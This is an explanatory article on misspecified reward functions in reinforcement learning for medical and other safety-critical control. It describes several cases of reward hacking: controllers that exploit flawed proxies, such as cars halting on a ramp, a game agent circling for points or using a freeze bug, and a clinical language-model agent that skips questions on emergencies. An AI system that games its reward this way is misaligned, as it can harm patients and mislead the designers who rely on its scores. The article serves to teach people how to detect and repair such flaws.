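# Misspecified reward functions in safety-critical control: how to find, test and repair them

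## What a reward function specifies and when it is misspecified

Reinforcement learning methods train a controller by scoring what it does. At each step the controller observes its situation and acts, and a rule called the reward function turns what happened into a number. Training adjusts the controller to make the total of these numbers as large as possible. A designer writes the reward function, and in most systems it is the only description of the goal that training uses.

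A controller can go wrong when the rule that rewards it doesn't match the designers' purpose. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) recounts a well-known case from a racing game. The designers rewarded the controller for points collected along the track, although the object was to win the race. Targets reappeared at one spot, so the controller drove in circles there and never finished. This was harmless in a game, but the same kind of mistake can injure people in ventilator control, insulin dosing, sepsis treatment and driving, where researchers have also proposed using reinforcement learning. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) notes that a policy can exploit an omission in its reward and still be mathematically optimal. Saying exactly when a reward is at fault requires a few definitions, which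 one medical decision can illustrate.

### One decision, every hour

A mechanical ventilator breathes for patients who cannot breathe adequately on their own. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation* (Prasad, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) reports that about 40% of intensive-care patients are on one at any given hour. Taking a patient off the ventilator is called weaning, and doing it too late can lead to pneumonia, delirium and drug dependence. Doing it too early can lead to reintubation (putting the breathing tube back) within two or three days and a longer stay in intensive care. Clinicians disagree about the best weaning protocol.

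Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the problem to one choice an hour: ventilator on, or ventilator off. They model it as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form for repeated decisions, which has these parts:

- The state $s_t$ is a description of the patient at hour $t$. Here it is a list of 32 features, among them age, ventilator settings, vital signs, sedatives, hours on the ventilator so far and the number of reintubations.
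- The action $a_t$ is the choice made at that hour, on or off.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and action. Nobody knows them for real patients.
- The reward $R_t$ is the number for that hour. In this case it combines penalties for long ventilation, for reintubation and for abnormal vital signs off the ventilator.
- The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

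The Markov assumption is that the present state and action contain everything relevant to what happens next. Riachi and colleagues point out that putting enough history into the state always satisfies it, but hospital charts may not hold enough. For example, muscle weakness that leaves a patient unable to protect the airway matters a great deal for weaning, and the 2017 ventilator study lists it among the factors that chart data do not directly show.

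A policy $\pi$ is the controller's rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value is the total discounted reward that it earns on average, over the patients who arrive and the chance events that follow:

$$V(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t \;\Big|\; \pi\Big]$$

An optimal policy is one with the highest value, so changing the discount factor changes the controller's objective. The 2020 study uses $\gamma = 0.9$ with hourly steps, so a penalty one day ahead has 8% of its full weight and a penalty two days ahead has 0.6%. If the reward penalized a reintubation only when it happened, a reintubation two days after the tube came out would barely affect the decision to remove it. Prasad and colleagues avoid this by applying the penalty during the hours off the ventilator before the reintubation.

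### Separating behaviour from its score

Most of the methods for checking a reward rely on writing it as a weighted sum. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be a list of features, the things the designer thinks worth counting, and let $w$ be a list of weights, one for each. Then

$$R = w \cdot \phi = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots + w_k\phi_k$$

A weighted sum of features is less restrictive than it seems, because a feature can be any function of state and action. Choosing the weights is usually the hard part. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of driving, which involves trading off following distance, speed, pedestrians and lane changes. Although they could both drive well, they did not believe they could write down the weights.

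They also give the short derivation on which a good deal of later work depends. Put the weighted sum into the definition of value, and move the weights outside the sum and the average, since they are constants:

$$V(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w\cdot\phi_t\Big] = w \cdot E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_t\Big] = w \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature. It depends on what the policy does and how patients respond, but not on the weights. We can therefore compute $\mu(\pi)$ once and score the policy under any weights by taking the dot product of the two vectors.

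A made-up example shows the use of this. Take three features, each equal to −1 when it occurs and 0 otherwise: an hour on the ventilator, a reintubation, an hour of abnormal vital signs off the ventilator. A policy that never weans anybody collects $-(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = -10$ on the first feature and nothing on the other two. Suppose a cautious policy has feature expectations $(-6, -0.1, -0.5)$ and an eager one $(-3, -0.6, -2)$. Their values under five sets of weights are:

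| Weights (ventilated hours, reintubations, abnormal hours) | Never wean | Cautious | Eager | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | −1.00 | −0.77 | −1.12 | Cautious |
| 1, 0, 0 | −10.00 | −6.00 | −3.00 | Eager |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | −3.33 | −2.20 | −1.87 | Eager |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.00 | −0.30 | −1.30 | Never wean |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | −2.00 | −1.44 | −1.64 | Cautious |

Each policy behaves the same way in every row. Equal weights favour the eager policy, even though they look neutral, because ventilated hours add up while a reintubation is a single event. A designer who only compares how bad one ventilated hour is with how bad one reintubation is will miss this.

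The equation also implies that two policies with nearly the same feature expectations have nearly the same value. Abbeel and Ng show that if the distance between the two vectors is at most $\epsilon$ and the weights have length at most 1, the values differ by at most $\epsilon$. If no feature records some difference between two policies, no choice of weights can make the reward sensitive to it. If the designer had left reintubation out of $\phi$, tuning the other two weights could at best have accounted for it indirectly, through any correlation between reintubation and the other two features.

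### When a proxy is misspecified

The true reward is the one that would express what the designer wants. The designer normally cannot write it down, and in experiments the researchers stipulate it. The proxy reward is the one actually written and optimised. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call a proxy misspecified when

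$$V_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) < V_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{true}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{proxy}}$ is the best policy for the proxy, $\pi_{\text{true}}$ is the best policy for the true reward, and the true reward scores both.

Suppose the first row of the table is the true reward and the three policies are the only ones available. The weights $(1,0,0)$ select the eager policy, whose true value is −1.12 against −0.77 for the cautious one, so this proxy is misspecified. Equal weights are also misspecified. The weights $(0, 0.5, 0.5)$ do not penalize time on the ventilator and select the policy that never weans, which has a true value of −1.00. All three weights in the last row are wrong, two of them by a factor of about two, but they still select the cautious policy, so this proxy is not misspecified under the definition.

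Because the test compares policies, a proxy can pass it while disagreeing with the true reward in many places. Some disagreements are always harmless, such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that it is also harmless to add $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward at each step, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state, such as a rough score for how close the patient is to recovery. In the discounted total, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the patient's condition at the start and not on the policy, so the ranking of policies does not change. They also proved that any other kind of added term may change the optimal policy, unless one assumes more about the decision process.

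Outside those safe families, how much damage a proxy's errors do depends on the case. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that a proxy with a very bad optimal policy may need correcting on only a few transitions (single steps from one state to the next). In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that some errors speed up learning. They study policy gradient, a training method that shifts probability towards outputs that scored above average. An output of middling quality can draw in so much probability that training stalls around it, and a proxy that wrongly scores that output low prevents the stall. Their proofs cover a simplified language model answering a single prompt, so they are weak evidence about a ventilator controller trained from hospital records by another method. Still, I think that for any learner, the number of errors in a proxy does not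 show how much damage it will do.

### Simulators and records

A designer with a simulator can check a proxy reward directly by training a policy on it, running the policy ten thousand times and watching what it does. Failures in simulation do little harm, and Riachi and colleagues observe that much of the success of reinforcement learning has come from games and simulated robots, where exploration is fast and unconstrained.

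A hospital usually has batch data, which is a fixed set of recorded trajectories, and analysts cannot try new actions. Each trajectory lists one patient's states and actions in order. The 2020 ventilator study, for example, has data from 6,883 admissions. The policy that produced the records is called the behaviour policy. Here it is the past practice of many clinicians, which nobody wrote down, so analysts must estimate it from the same records.

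Learning from records can produce a bad policy even under a sensible reward. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained a controller to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a suspected infection with organ dysfunction. The reward was positive if the patient survived and negative otherwise, which is about as close to a true reward as medicine offers. Yet the learned policy tended to give the sickest patients minimal treatment. In the records, nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated the largely untried alternative above the treatment with a known poor outcome. In another experiment, the controller could decide only whether to intubate, and it intubated far more readily than clinicians did. This stopped when it could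 also choose other treatments. An absurd policy is therefore a reason to check the data and the list of actions before rewriting the reward.

### Estimating a policy from other people's decisions

Estimating how a new policy would perform from data that another policy produced is called off-policy evaluation. The oldest approach reweights the records. For each trajectory, compute the importance weight

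$$\rho = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{behaviour}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

which is the probability of the recorded actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the behaviour policy. Suppose clinicians kept a patient on for two hours and then took the tube out, and that they make those choices in those states with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The new policy makes them with probabilities 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The weight is $\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{2}{3}\times 4 \approx 1.78$, so this patient counts for rather more than one. The estimated value is the average over all patients of weight times total discounted reward.

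Importance sampling needs no model of how patients respond. It weights each recorded trajectory by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the behaviour policy. Each probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the patient's response probabilities. The response probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel. The estimate is right on average if the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action the new policy might take, and if the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

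Right on average can still mean useless in a given sample. If a few patients carry nearly all the weight, the estimate is an average over those few. The usual measure is Kish's effective sample size:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum \rho)^2}{\sum \rho^2}$$

For four patients with weights 1, 1, 1, 1, the formula gives $N_{\text{eff}} = 4^2/4 = 4$, so all four count fully. With weights 3, 1, 0, 0, it gives $4^2/10 = 1.6$. The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. If outcomes are independent and have the same variance $\sigma^2$, the weighted average has variance $\sigma^2/N_{\text{eff}}$, the same as a plain average over $N_{\text{eff}}$ patients.

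Effective sample sizes are often very small in practice. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 test patients, and on average only 25 had a non-zero weight under their learned policy. (They call that count the effective sample size; Kish's figure can only be equal or smaller.) A policy that always picks one action per state gives zero weight to every patient whose clinicians departed from it even once, so patients with long stays are the most likely to be excluded. Those with non-zero weight had stays averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals, against 13 in the full data. One of the study's estimators even ranked never treating anybody above all the other policies, because the patients who had received no treatment were at low risk to begin with.

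The effective sample size can also be small when sequences are short. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated drug choices for 44,894 stroke patients with only two decisions each, and the effective sample size was about 94 patients, or 0.21% of the cohort. Clinicians chose the most common of the six treatments about 35 times as often as the rarest. Because the effective sample size was so small, Rhee replaced importance weights with a fitted model of each policy's future reward, which reduces the variance but makes the estimates depend on the model.

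The choice of reward affects how reliably a policy can be evaluated from existing records, because it determines which policy needs evaluating. In the 2020 ventilator study, on stretches of about 20 hours from the test admissions, a reward that penalised only long ventilation led to a policy with an effective sample size of 8, compared with 304 for a reward that penalised only reintubation. Clinicians tend to wean patients late, so their records contain little about what happens under a policy that weans sooner. The study builds on this to define a test for rewards. A reward is admissible if the resulting policy stays close enough to past performance and the records can support a firm estimate of its value.

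### Why safety-critical settings are harder

Designers usually fix a reward by training a controller, seeing what it does wrong, editing the reward and training again. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe this loop as slow and ad hoc. A more serious problem for a ventilator is that, without a trustworthy simulator, designers can only see the controller's mistakes by letting it make them on patients.

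The true outcome is also a late and coarse signal. Death may come days after a treatment decision, and a single number at the end of a stay gives training little information. Designers therefore add shorter-term targets, although Gottesman and colleagues warn that such targets, for example a particular blood pressure, may not track survival well. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores each patient +1 or −1 for survival at 90 days, then adds rewards along the way for improvement in a severity score and in driving pressure, a measure of the strain on the lungs. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) argues against using mortality because the underlying disease affects it so heavily, and favours the number of ventilator-free days in the first month.

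A reward based on an outcome that everyone cares about can mislead for a related reason. Rhee's first reward used disability three months after the stroke, and the learned policy appeared to beat physicians by 0.0069 in reward units (p = 0.048), the kind of result that gets a policy recommended. But three-month disability largely reflects how ill the patient was on arrival. When Rhee subtracted the disability predicted from admission data alone, the advantage shrank to 0.0033 (p = 0.132). Rhee treats the subtraction as a stress test, not an estimate of the drugs' effects, and the data come from one national registry.

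Some of what the designer wants to reward is never recorded. The ideal weaning reward would compare the time of extubation with the time the patient became ready for it. According to the 2017 ventilator study, a successful extubation shows only that the patient was ready by then, perhaps many hours earlier, and a failed breathing trial doesn't show how premature the attempt was. The designer therefore has to build the reward from quantities the ward measures, such as hours on the ventilator, reintubations and vital signs.

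## Writing the first reward, and the mistakes first drafts contain

Whoever writes a reward has to choose which outcomes to count, how to measure them, how heavily to weight each one, and over what period and area to measure them. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort the mistakes people make in these choices into three types:

- An ontological error uses the wrong quantity to capture the right goal, such as average speed in place of commuting time.
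- Misweighting counts the right quantities but gets their relative importance wrong.
- A scope error measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time.

Researchers had already reported many cases of reward hacking, in which a controller exploits flaws in its reward. Pan and colleagues present their study as the first systematic one. They defined a true reward for each of four simulated tasks and wrote nine flawed proxies. They then trained controllers on each proxy and scored them on the true reward, using neural networks of increasing size. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

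| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Error type | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID restrictions | Penalty on illness too small | Misweighting | No | No |
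| COVID restrictions | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Smooth movement given too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Atari game | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk replaces treatment cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

As the networks grew, the true reward fell with five of the nine proxies. In four of those five cases it fell suddenly, when the controller switched to a different kind of behaviour past a certain network size. The other four proxies did no harm, so a controller will not necessarily exploit a flaw in its reward. Only one of the four misweighted proxies caused harm, compared with three of the four ontological errors and the single scope error. Nine hand-made examples are too few to rank the types by danger, but they give designers no reason to put all their effort into tuning weights.

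### What to count, and how to measure it

The outcomes a reward should count can differ between patients. *Towards Effective Patient Simulators* (Liventsev, Härmä and Petković, 2021) points out that survival is a good enough result in the most severe conditions but not in milder ones, and that patients have their own preferences.

The COVID task shows what can happen when a designer leaves out an outcome. It simulates a population based on data from Austin, Texas. Each day the controller sees test results and can tighten, loosen or keep the social-distancing rules, which have five levels. The true reward balances health, the economy and politics, while the proxy omits politics. Larger networks tightened the rules earlier, before there were clear signs of an outbreak in intensive-care wards. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but it scored badly on the true reward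 because restrictions without visible illness may provoke unrest. Pan and colleagues class this omission as an ontological error, though it could equally count as misweighting, with a weight of zero on politics.

A designer who has the right outcome in mind can still choose the wrong measure of it. The main example in the study is a highway where cars join from a ramp. The controller sets the acceleration of some of the cars, based on their positions and speeds and those of the cars directly ahead and behind. The other cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which drivers go as fast as they can but brake when they get too close to the car in front. The true reward favours short average commutes. The proxy uses average speed instead, which seems reasonable because congestion slows cars and lengthens trips.

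Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp and never merge. Highway cars greatly outnumber ramp cars and no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose. But the average commute became much longer because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

Average speed and average trip time can rank the same two outcomes in opposite order. In a made-up example, twenty cars are on the highway at 25 metres per second and one car is on the ramp. If the car merges and everyone slows to 23, the average speed is 23. If it stops, the average is 20 × 25 / 21 = 23.8, so the proxy reward is higher. Over one kilometre, merging gives everyone a trip of about 43 seconds. If the car instead stops for an hour, the other twenty trips take 40 seconds each, but the average trip takes about 210 seconds. However long the car waits,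 it lowers the average speed by only a fixed amount, but its wait can raise the average trip time without limit.

A proxy reward can also work well. In the Atari game Riverraid, the player flies a plane over a river. One proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and collected points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. However, some controllers exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

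### What the weights imply

Weights set exchange rates between outcomes, and a designer can work out those rates before training anything. Parbhoo, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models*, give a reward for choosing HIV drugs that suits this exercise. While the virus is detectable, the reward at each step is

$$r_t = -0.7\log V_t + 0.6\log C_t - 0.2\,M_t$$

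where $V_t$ is the amount of virus in the blood, $C_t$ is the count of CD4 cells (the immune cells that HIV attacks) and $M_t$ is the number of viral mutations, which can make drugs stop working. When the virus falls below the detection limit, a bonus of 5 replaces the first term. Parbhoo and colleagues gave viral load the largest weight because it is often the earliest sign that a treatment is failing.

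The bonus of 5 offsets the penalty for 25 mutations, and the patient can earn it again at each visit, about every six months. An HIV specialist could judge whether that trade-off is sensible without knowing reinforcement learning. Parbhoo and colleagues also tested other weights for viral load and cell count.

As in the ventilator example, wrong weights can leave the best policy unchanged. This may be why three of the four misweighted proxies in the 2022 study did no harm, although one of those three became harmful with longer training. In that experiment, the other one on Riverraid, the true reward favoured staying alive and moving smoothly, and the proxy gave smoothness too little weight. Larger networks did not lower the true reward, but with longer training it rose at first and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. A designer who stopped training early would have concluded that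 the proxy was fine.

### Over what time and place

Pan and colleagues illustrate a scope error with a city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. In their similar experiment on the merging road, the proxy measured speed only near the merge, and larger neural networks again switched suddenly to behaviour that scored badly on the true reward.

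In medicine, the boundary is more often a time limit. The HIV controller plans over 30 months and the sepsis controller in the same study plans over 20 hours, so later outcomes count only if the reward includes a proxy for them. The mutation penalty is such a proxy for HIV, because mutations can leave a patient with fewer drug options in the future.

Length of stay is a tempting outcome to use in a reward because hospitals record it for every patient. Suppose a designer subtracts 1 point for each day in hospital and 100 points for a death in hospital. A patient has a 1% chance of dying at home if discharged after five more days and a 15% chance if discharged today, and would not die on the ward in either case. Under this reward, staying loses 5 points and leaving loses none, so the controller learns to discharge the patient today. If the designer also counts deaths at home, staying loses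 an expected 5 + 1 = 6 points and leaving loses 15, so the controller learns to keep the patient for the five days.

The daily penalty has a second fault, which this correction does not fix. It stops when a patient dies as well as when a patient goes home. If no treatment can save a patient, death on day 1 incurs a penalty of 101 points and death on day 30 a penalty of 130, so the earlier death scores higher. The designer could remove this incentive by penalising every death as though the patient had stayed for the longest period the reward covers.

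### Stronger controllers and correlated proxies

In the highway experiment, a designer who tested the average-speed reward with a small network would have seen cars merging normally and had no reason to change the reward. The fault appeared only in a larger network trained on the same reward.

Pan and colleagues also tested ways other than network size to make a controller more capable. When they let the traffic controller set acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. When they increased random testing in the COVID simulation, which gave the controller better information, the true reward fell slightly. Any upgrade to the network, sensors or controls is therefore a reason to retest an old reward. Because the sudden shifts came with little warning, they also propose detectors that compare a new policy with a trusted one.

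A bad proxy can still correlate positively with the true reward, so checking the correlation can miss it. Pan and colleagues ran controllers 30 times each and computed the correlation between the two rewards. In most cases it was strongly positive, yet the true reward still fell as networks grew. The study's most vivid example, the highway merge with average speed as the proxy, is atypical because it was the only case tested with a negative correlation.

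The correlation covers only the situations that one policy brings about, and further training changes the policy. Pan and colleagues measured it when training was less than 1% complete and again at the point of highest proxy reward, by which time it had dropped but was still high. The check has some value, since the pairs of rewards with very high correlation showed no reward hacking and the pair with a negative correlation showed the most. But a moderately high correlation early in training is weak evidence about where training will end up.

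### Treatment cost and health risk

In the insulin task, a controller reads a noisy glucose sensor every five minutes and chooses a dose for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The proxy reward is a medical index of the risk from unhealthy glucose levels. The true reward is the expected cost of insulin and any emergency visits for hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar).

Larger networks reduced the risk of hypoglycaemia more than smaller ones but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at \$1,350 and a unit of insulin at \$0.32, and found that the larger networks' treatment cost more overall. They therefore count this as a case where the proxy led to a worse policy.

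At those prices, one avoided visit pays for 1,350 / 0.32 ≈ 4,200 units of insulin. If better control takes 10 extra units a day, the extra 3,650 units a year cost \$1,168, so it saves money only if it prevents at least 0.87 visits a year. Better control that prevented one emergency every two years would therefore lower the true reward. The calculation includes the hospital bill for each emergency but not the danger or distress to the patient.

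Pan and colleagues defend the choice by pointing out that a patient with little money may prefer the treatment with the lowest expected cost to the one with the lowest risk. Many people with diabetes do face this constraint. Still, most clinicians would probably call the larger networks' policy the better treatment, and later papers using this task instead treat health risk as the true reward and cost as the proxy.

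The mathematics allows the true and proxy rewards to swap roles. If each reward has a single best policy, the definition of misspecification is symmetrical: when the best policy for health risk is not the best for cost, the best policy for cost is not the best for health risk either. The experiment can show that the two goals conflict, but the researchers decide which one to call the true reward. The same applies to the COVID task, where some public-health officials would welcome a policy that acts before the wards fill up. When a study reports that a controller became misaligned, readers should check which reward the researchers chose as the true one before judging how bad the behaviour was.

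### First drafts for sepsis

Researchers have written many reward functions for sepsis treatment, and these show how fixing one problem can introduce another. The best-known controller is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*. It chooses doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Its reward depends only on whether the patient survives.

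Such a reward counts side effects only if they kill the patient, and it gives a single number for a long series of decisions. *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) divides up to 80 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps, or up to twenty treatment decisions. Wu and colleagues note that the AI Clinician tended to prescribe high doses of vasopressors, which recent guidelines no longer favour at the start of treatment.

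Their own reward adds a score for organ failure called SOFA, which runs from 0 to 24, with higher numbers for sicker patients. The final step earns +24 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −24 otherwise. Each earlier step earns

$$r_t = 0.6 \times (\text{SOFA}_t - \text{SOFA}_{t+1})$$

so the controller gains 0.6 for every point of improvement and loses the same for every point of decline. This looks much like the harmless additions that Ng, Harada and Russell identified. But if later rewards count fully, these terms add up to 0.6 times the difference between the first score and the last. The policy affects the last score, so the added term can change which policy is best.

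The rewards for survival and death differ by 48, so raising a patient's chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.48 to the expected reward. A one-point improvement in SOFA adds 0.6, as much as 1.25 percentage points of survival. A treatment that improved the final SOFA score by four points but killed one extra patient in twenty would therefore leave the expected reward unchanged.

Discounting makes the trade-off worse. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward nineteen steps away keeps only 13.5% of its value, so the gap between survival and death shrinks from 48 points to about 6.5. An immediate one-point improvement in SOFA would then count as much as a rise of about 9 percentage points in the chance of survival. A designer who chose 24 and 0.6 to make survival dominate could undo this just by changing the discount factor.

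Wu and colleagues estimate that their policy would achieve 97.81% survival, against 83.26% for clinicians. To get the 97.81%, they estimated the policy's expected total reward from past records, then used the survival rate of patients with similar totals. An error that inflates the estimated reward therefore also inflates the estimated survival rate. They acknowledge that the reward is based only on survival and SOFA, and they want a later version to reflect organ function more accurately. They also suggest that treatment methods should consider cost, side effects and time in intensive care.

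Another way to give more frequent feedback is to predict the risk of death at every step. On the advice of clinicians, Parbhoo and colleagues used the log odds of dying in hospital, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, as a cost for each four-hour period, where $p$ comes from a model fitted to part of the records. The controller minimises the total, but adding up log odds can give strange results. Suppose one patient has a 10% risk of death in each of two periods, and another has a 1% risk and then a 50% risk. The first patient's total is −2.2 − 2.2 = −4.4. The second patient's is −4.6 + 0 = −4.6, which is the lower cost even though this patient ends with an even chance of dying.

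A predicted risk also depends on what the prediction model learned. If the model associates a certain blood pressure with survival, a policy can earn reward by using drugs to produce that blood pressure, even if doing so doesn't help the patient.

### When the data are at fault

GYMIC, a sepsis simulator built from hospital records, combines several of these ideas. According to Liventsev and colleagues, it gives a large reward when the patient leaves intensive care, a large penalty when the patient dies, and smaller rewards or penalties for changes in SOFA and lactate, a blood marker that tends to rise in severe sepsis. Its developers also proposed penalizing strong treatment to encourage low doses.

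Liventsev and colleagues call this penalty an instance of confirmation bias, meaning that developers who know current practice build a simulator that rewards it and punishes the alternatives. If the purpose is to discover how much of a drug to give, the penalty already favors low doses, so finding that the best policy uses them would be weak evidence for low doses, even though they may well be right for most patients.

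Yet they also describe the penalty as necessary, because of a fault in the simulator. Some treatments appear only a few times in the records, and the patients who received them all happened to recover, so the simulator learned that these treatments always work. A controller trained in it will use them constantly, although in reality they are risky and may do great harm.

This can happen by chance alone. If a treatment saves 70% of patients and three patients receive it, all three survive about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). A simulator with 25 possible treatments and many kinds of patient will contain many such combinations of treatment and patient, and training will favor them because they have the highest apparent reward.

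As in the sepsis experiment by Gottesman and colleagues, the error comes from having too few records of the rare treatments, not from the reward for survival. More records of those treatments would correct it, but more records would not correct a reward for the wrong outcome and might help a controller exploit that reward more accurately. A penalty on strong treatment hides the error without correcting it. The penalty also discourages high doses for the patients who need them, and does nothing about a rare low-dose treatment that happened to succeed every time. Before adding a term to the reward, a designer should count how often the action that the controller overuses appears in the records, and in what kinds of patient.

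### Rewarding the questions as well as the answer

Similar choices arise when the controller is a language model that talks to a patient. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, compared rewards for the final decision alone with dense rewards, which also give credit along the way. They built three simulated tasks: reviewing medication refills, diagnosing chest or abdominal pain, and adjusting the dose of a blood thinner. The model starts with an incomplete case, asks for one finding at a time, and eventually commits to an action. The outcome-only reward is

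$$R = U - 0.03\,n$$

where $U$ is the value of the action for that patient's true condition and $n$ is the number of questions. An action worth 0.90 after three questions earns 0.81. Because Murphy and Saenz wrote the simulator, they could calculate the best possible policy exactly. In the diagnosis task, it asks about 3.9 questions per case.

Their dense reward adds credit for each answer that reduces uncertainty about the patient's condition. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when the condition is certain and highest when all possibilities are equally likely. They used this credit only in training and scored every model by the outcome-only formula. The results for diagnosis, with the two trained rows averaged over three training runs, were:

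| Training | Average score | Score on high-risk cases | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Outcome-only reward | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Dense reward | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |

With the outcome-only reward, the model's average score rose, but it asked fewer questions and did worse on emergencies. In one simulated emergency, it most often asked a single question and admitted the patient, whereas the best policy asks four and starts emergency treatment. The dense reward produced a higher average without the loss on high-risk cases, but the model still asked far fewer questions than the best policy.

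There is very little evidence on emergencies, because only 2 of the 60 test cases were high-risk. Murphy and Saenz also counted a case as within reach if at least one of twelve attempts scored close to the best policy. For high-risk cases, the average share within reach was 0.33 after outcome-only training and 0.50 after dense training, but the whole difference comes from one training run that lost one case. The 35 moderate-risk cases provide stronger evidence, as the share rose from 0.38 to 0.67.

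By the definition used so far, the outcome-only reward was not misspecified, because it was also the formula used to score the models. Training on a different reward found a policy that scored better on that formula. The fall in performance on high-risk cases is a separate problem, and it was possible because the score averages over all cases, so two emergencies among sixty patients have little effect. A designer who finds this unacceptable has to change the weight on emergencies, and more frequent feedback is no substitute.

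The dense reward also needs careful tuning. Its credit for a question is a coefficient $\lambda$ times the reduction in uncertainty. In the blood-thinner task, a useful question reduces uncertainty by about 0.33 units and carries a penalty of 0.03, so $\lambda$ must be at least about 0.09 to offset the penalty. The results matched this calculation. The model asked 1.2 questions per case with $\lambda = 0.03$, 2.7 with 0.1, and 4.1 with 0.2, while the best policy asks about 2.8. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the model asked about as many questions as the best policy but still scored slightly below the untrained model, so asking the right number of questions did not lead to better decisions.

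Dense rewards did not always protect high-risk patients either. In the refill task, the model scored 0.195 on high-risk cases after Murphy and Saenz trained it on good example conversations. Reinforcement learning then raised its overall score, but with both rewards the model learned to skip questions and its high-risk score fell, to 0.032 with the outcome-only reward and 0.043 with the dense one.

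In another experiment, 70% of the high-risk examples were removed from the initial training data for diagnosis. Reinforcement learning with the dense reward improved the model's typical result on emergencies from −0.285 to 0.092. But the reward did not make up for the missing examples, as the share of emergencies in which at least one of twelve attempts came close to the best policy fell from 100% to 14%.

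These patients are all synthetic and answer every question truthfully with a yes or no. Clinicians have not validated the values that Murphy and Saenz assigned to each action, and the experiments use a single small language model. Apart from the main diagnosis comparison, each result comes from one training run. The study is useful for seeing how a reward can change a model's questioning, but it does not estimate benefit or harm to real patients.

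### Revising by trial and error

Most designers expect to revise their first draft after seeing what a controller learns from it. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, warn that this process can overfit a reward to one learning algorithm. The designer keeps whichever version trained best, and that version may have trained well because of the particular algorithm and its settings. Another team that uses the published reward with a different algorithm may get a worse policy. The highway merge carries a related risk, since a designer who refined the reward with small networks would have tested it only on controllers that did not exploit it.

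Language models can now run this loop themselves. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods in which a language model writes several reward functions as code, a learning algorithm trains a policy on each, and the language model revises the most promising one. The tests use simulated robots, including mechanical arms, walking humanoids and machines that assist patients. For some tasks, the researchers chose a weaker learning algorithm, because a strong one succeeds under almost any reasonable reward, which hides the differences between rewards.

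The study also tested 30 individual design choices from these methods and from the researchers' own ideas. Only four clearly helped:

- judging each reward by the point in training where its policy earned the most of that reward
- giving the language model summarised feedback
- ranking rewards by task success
- showing the language model the last four rounds of the conversation

Many plausible refinements, including several of the researchers' own, made no clear difference. The researchers take this as a reason to doubt that intuitions about revising a reward carry over from one task to another.

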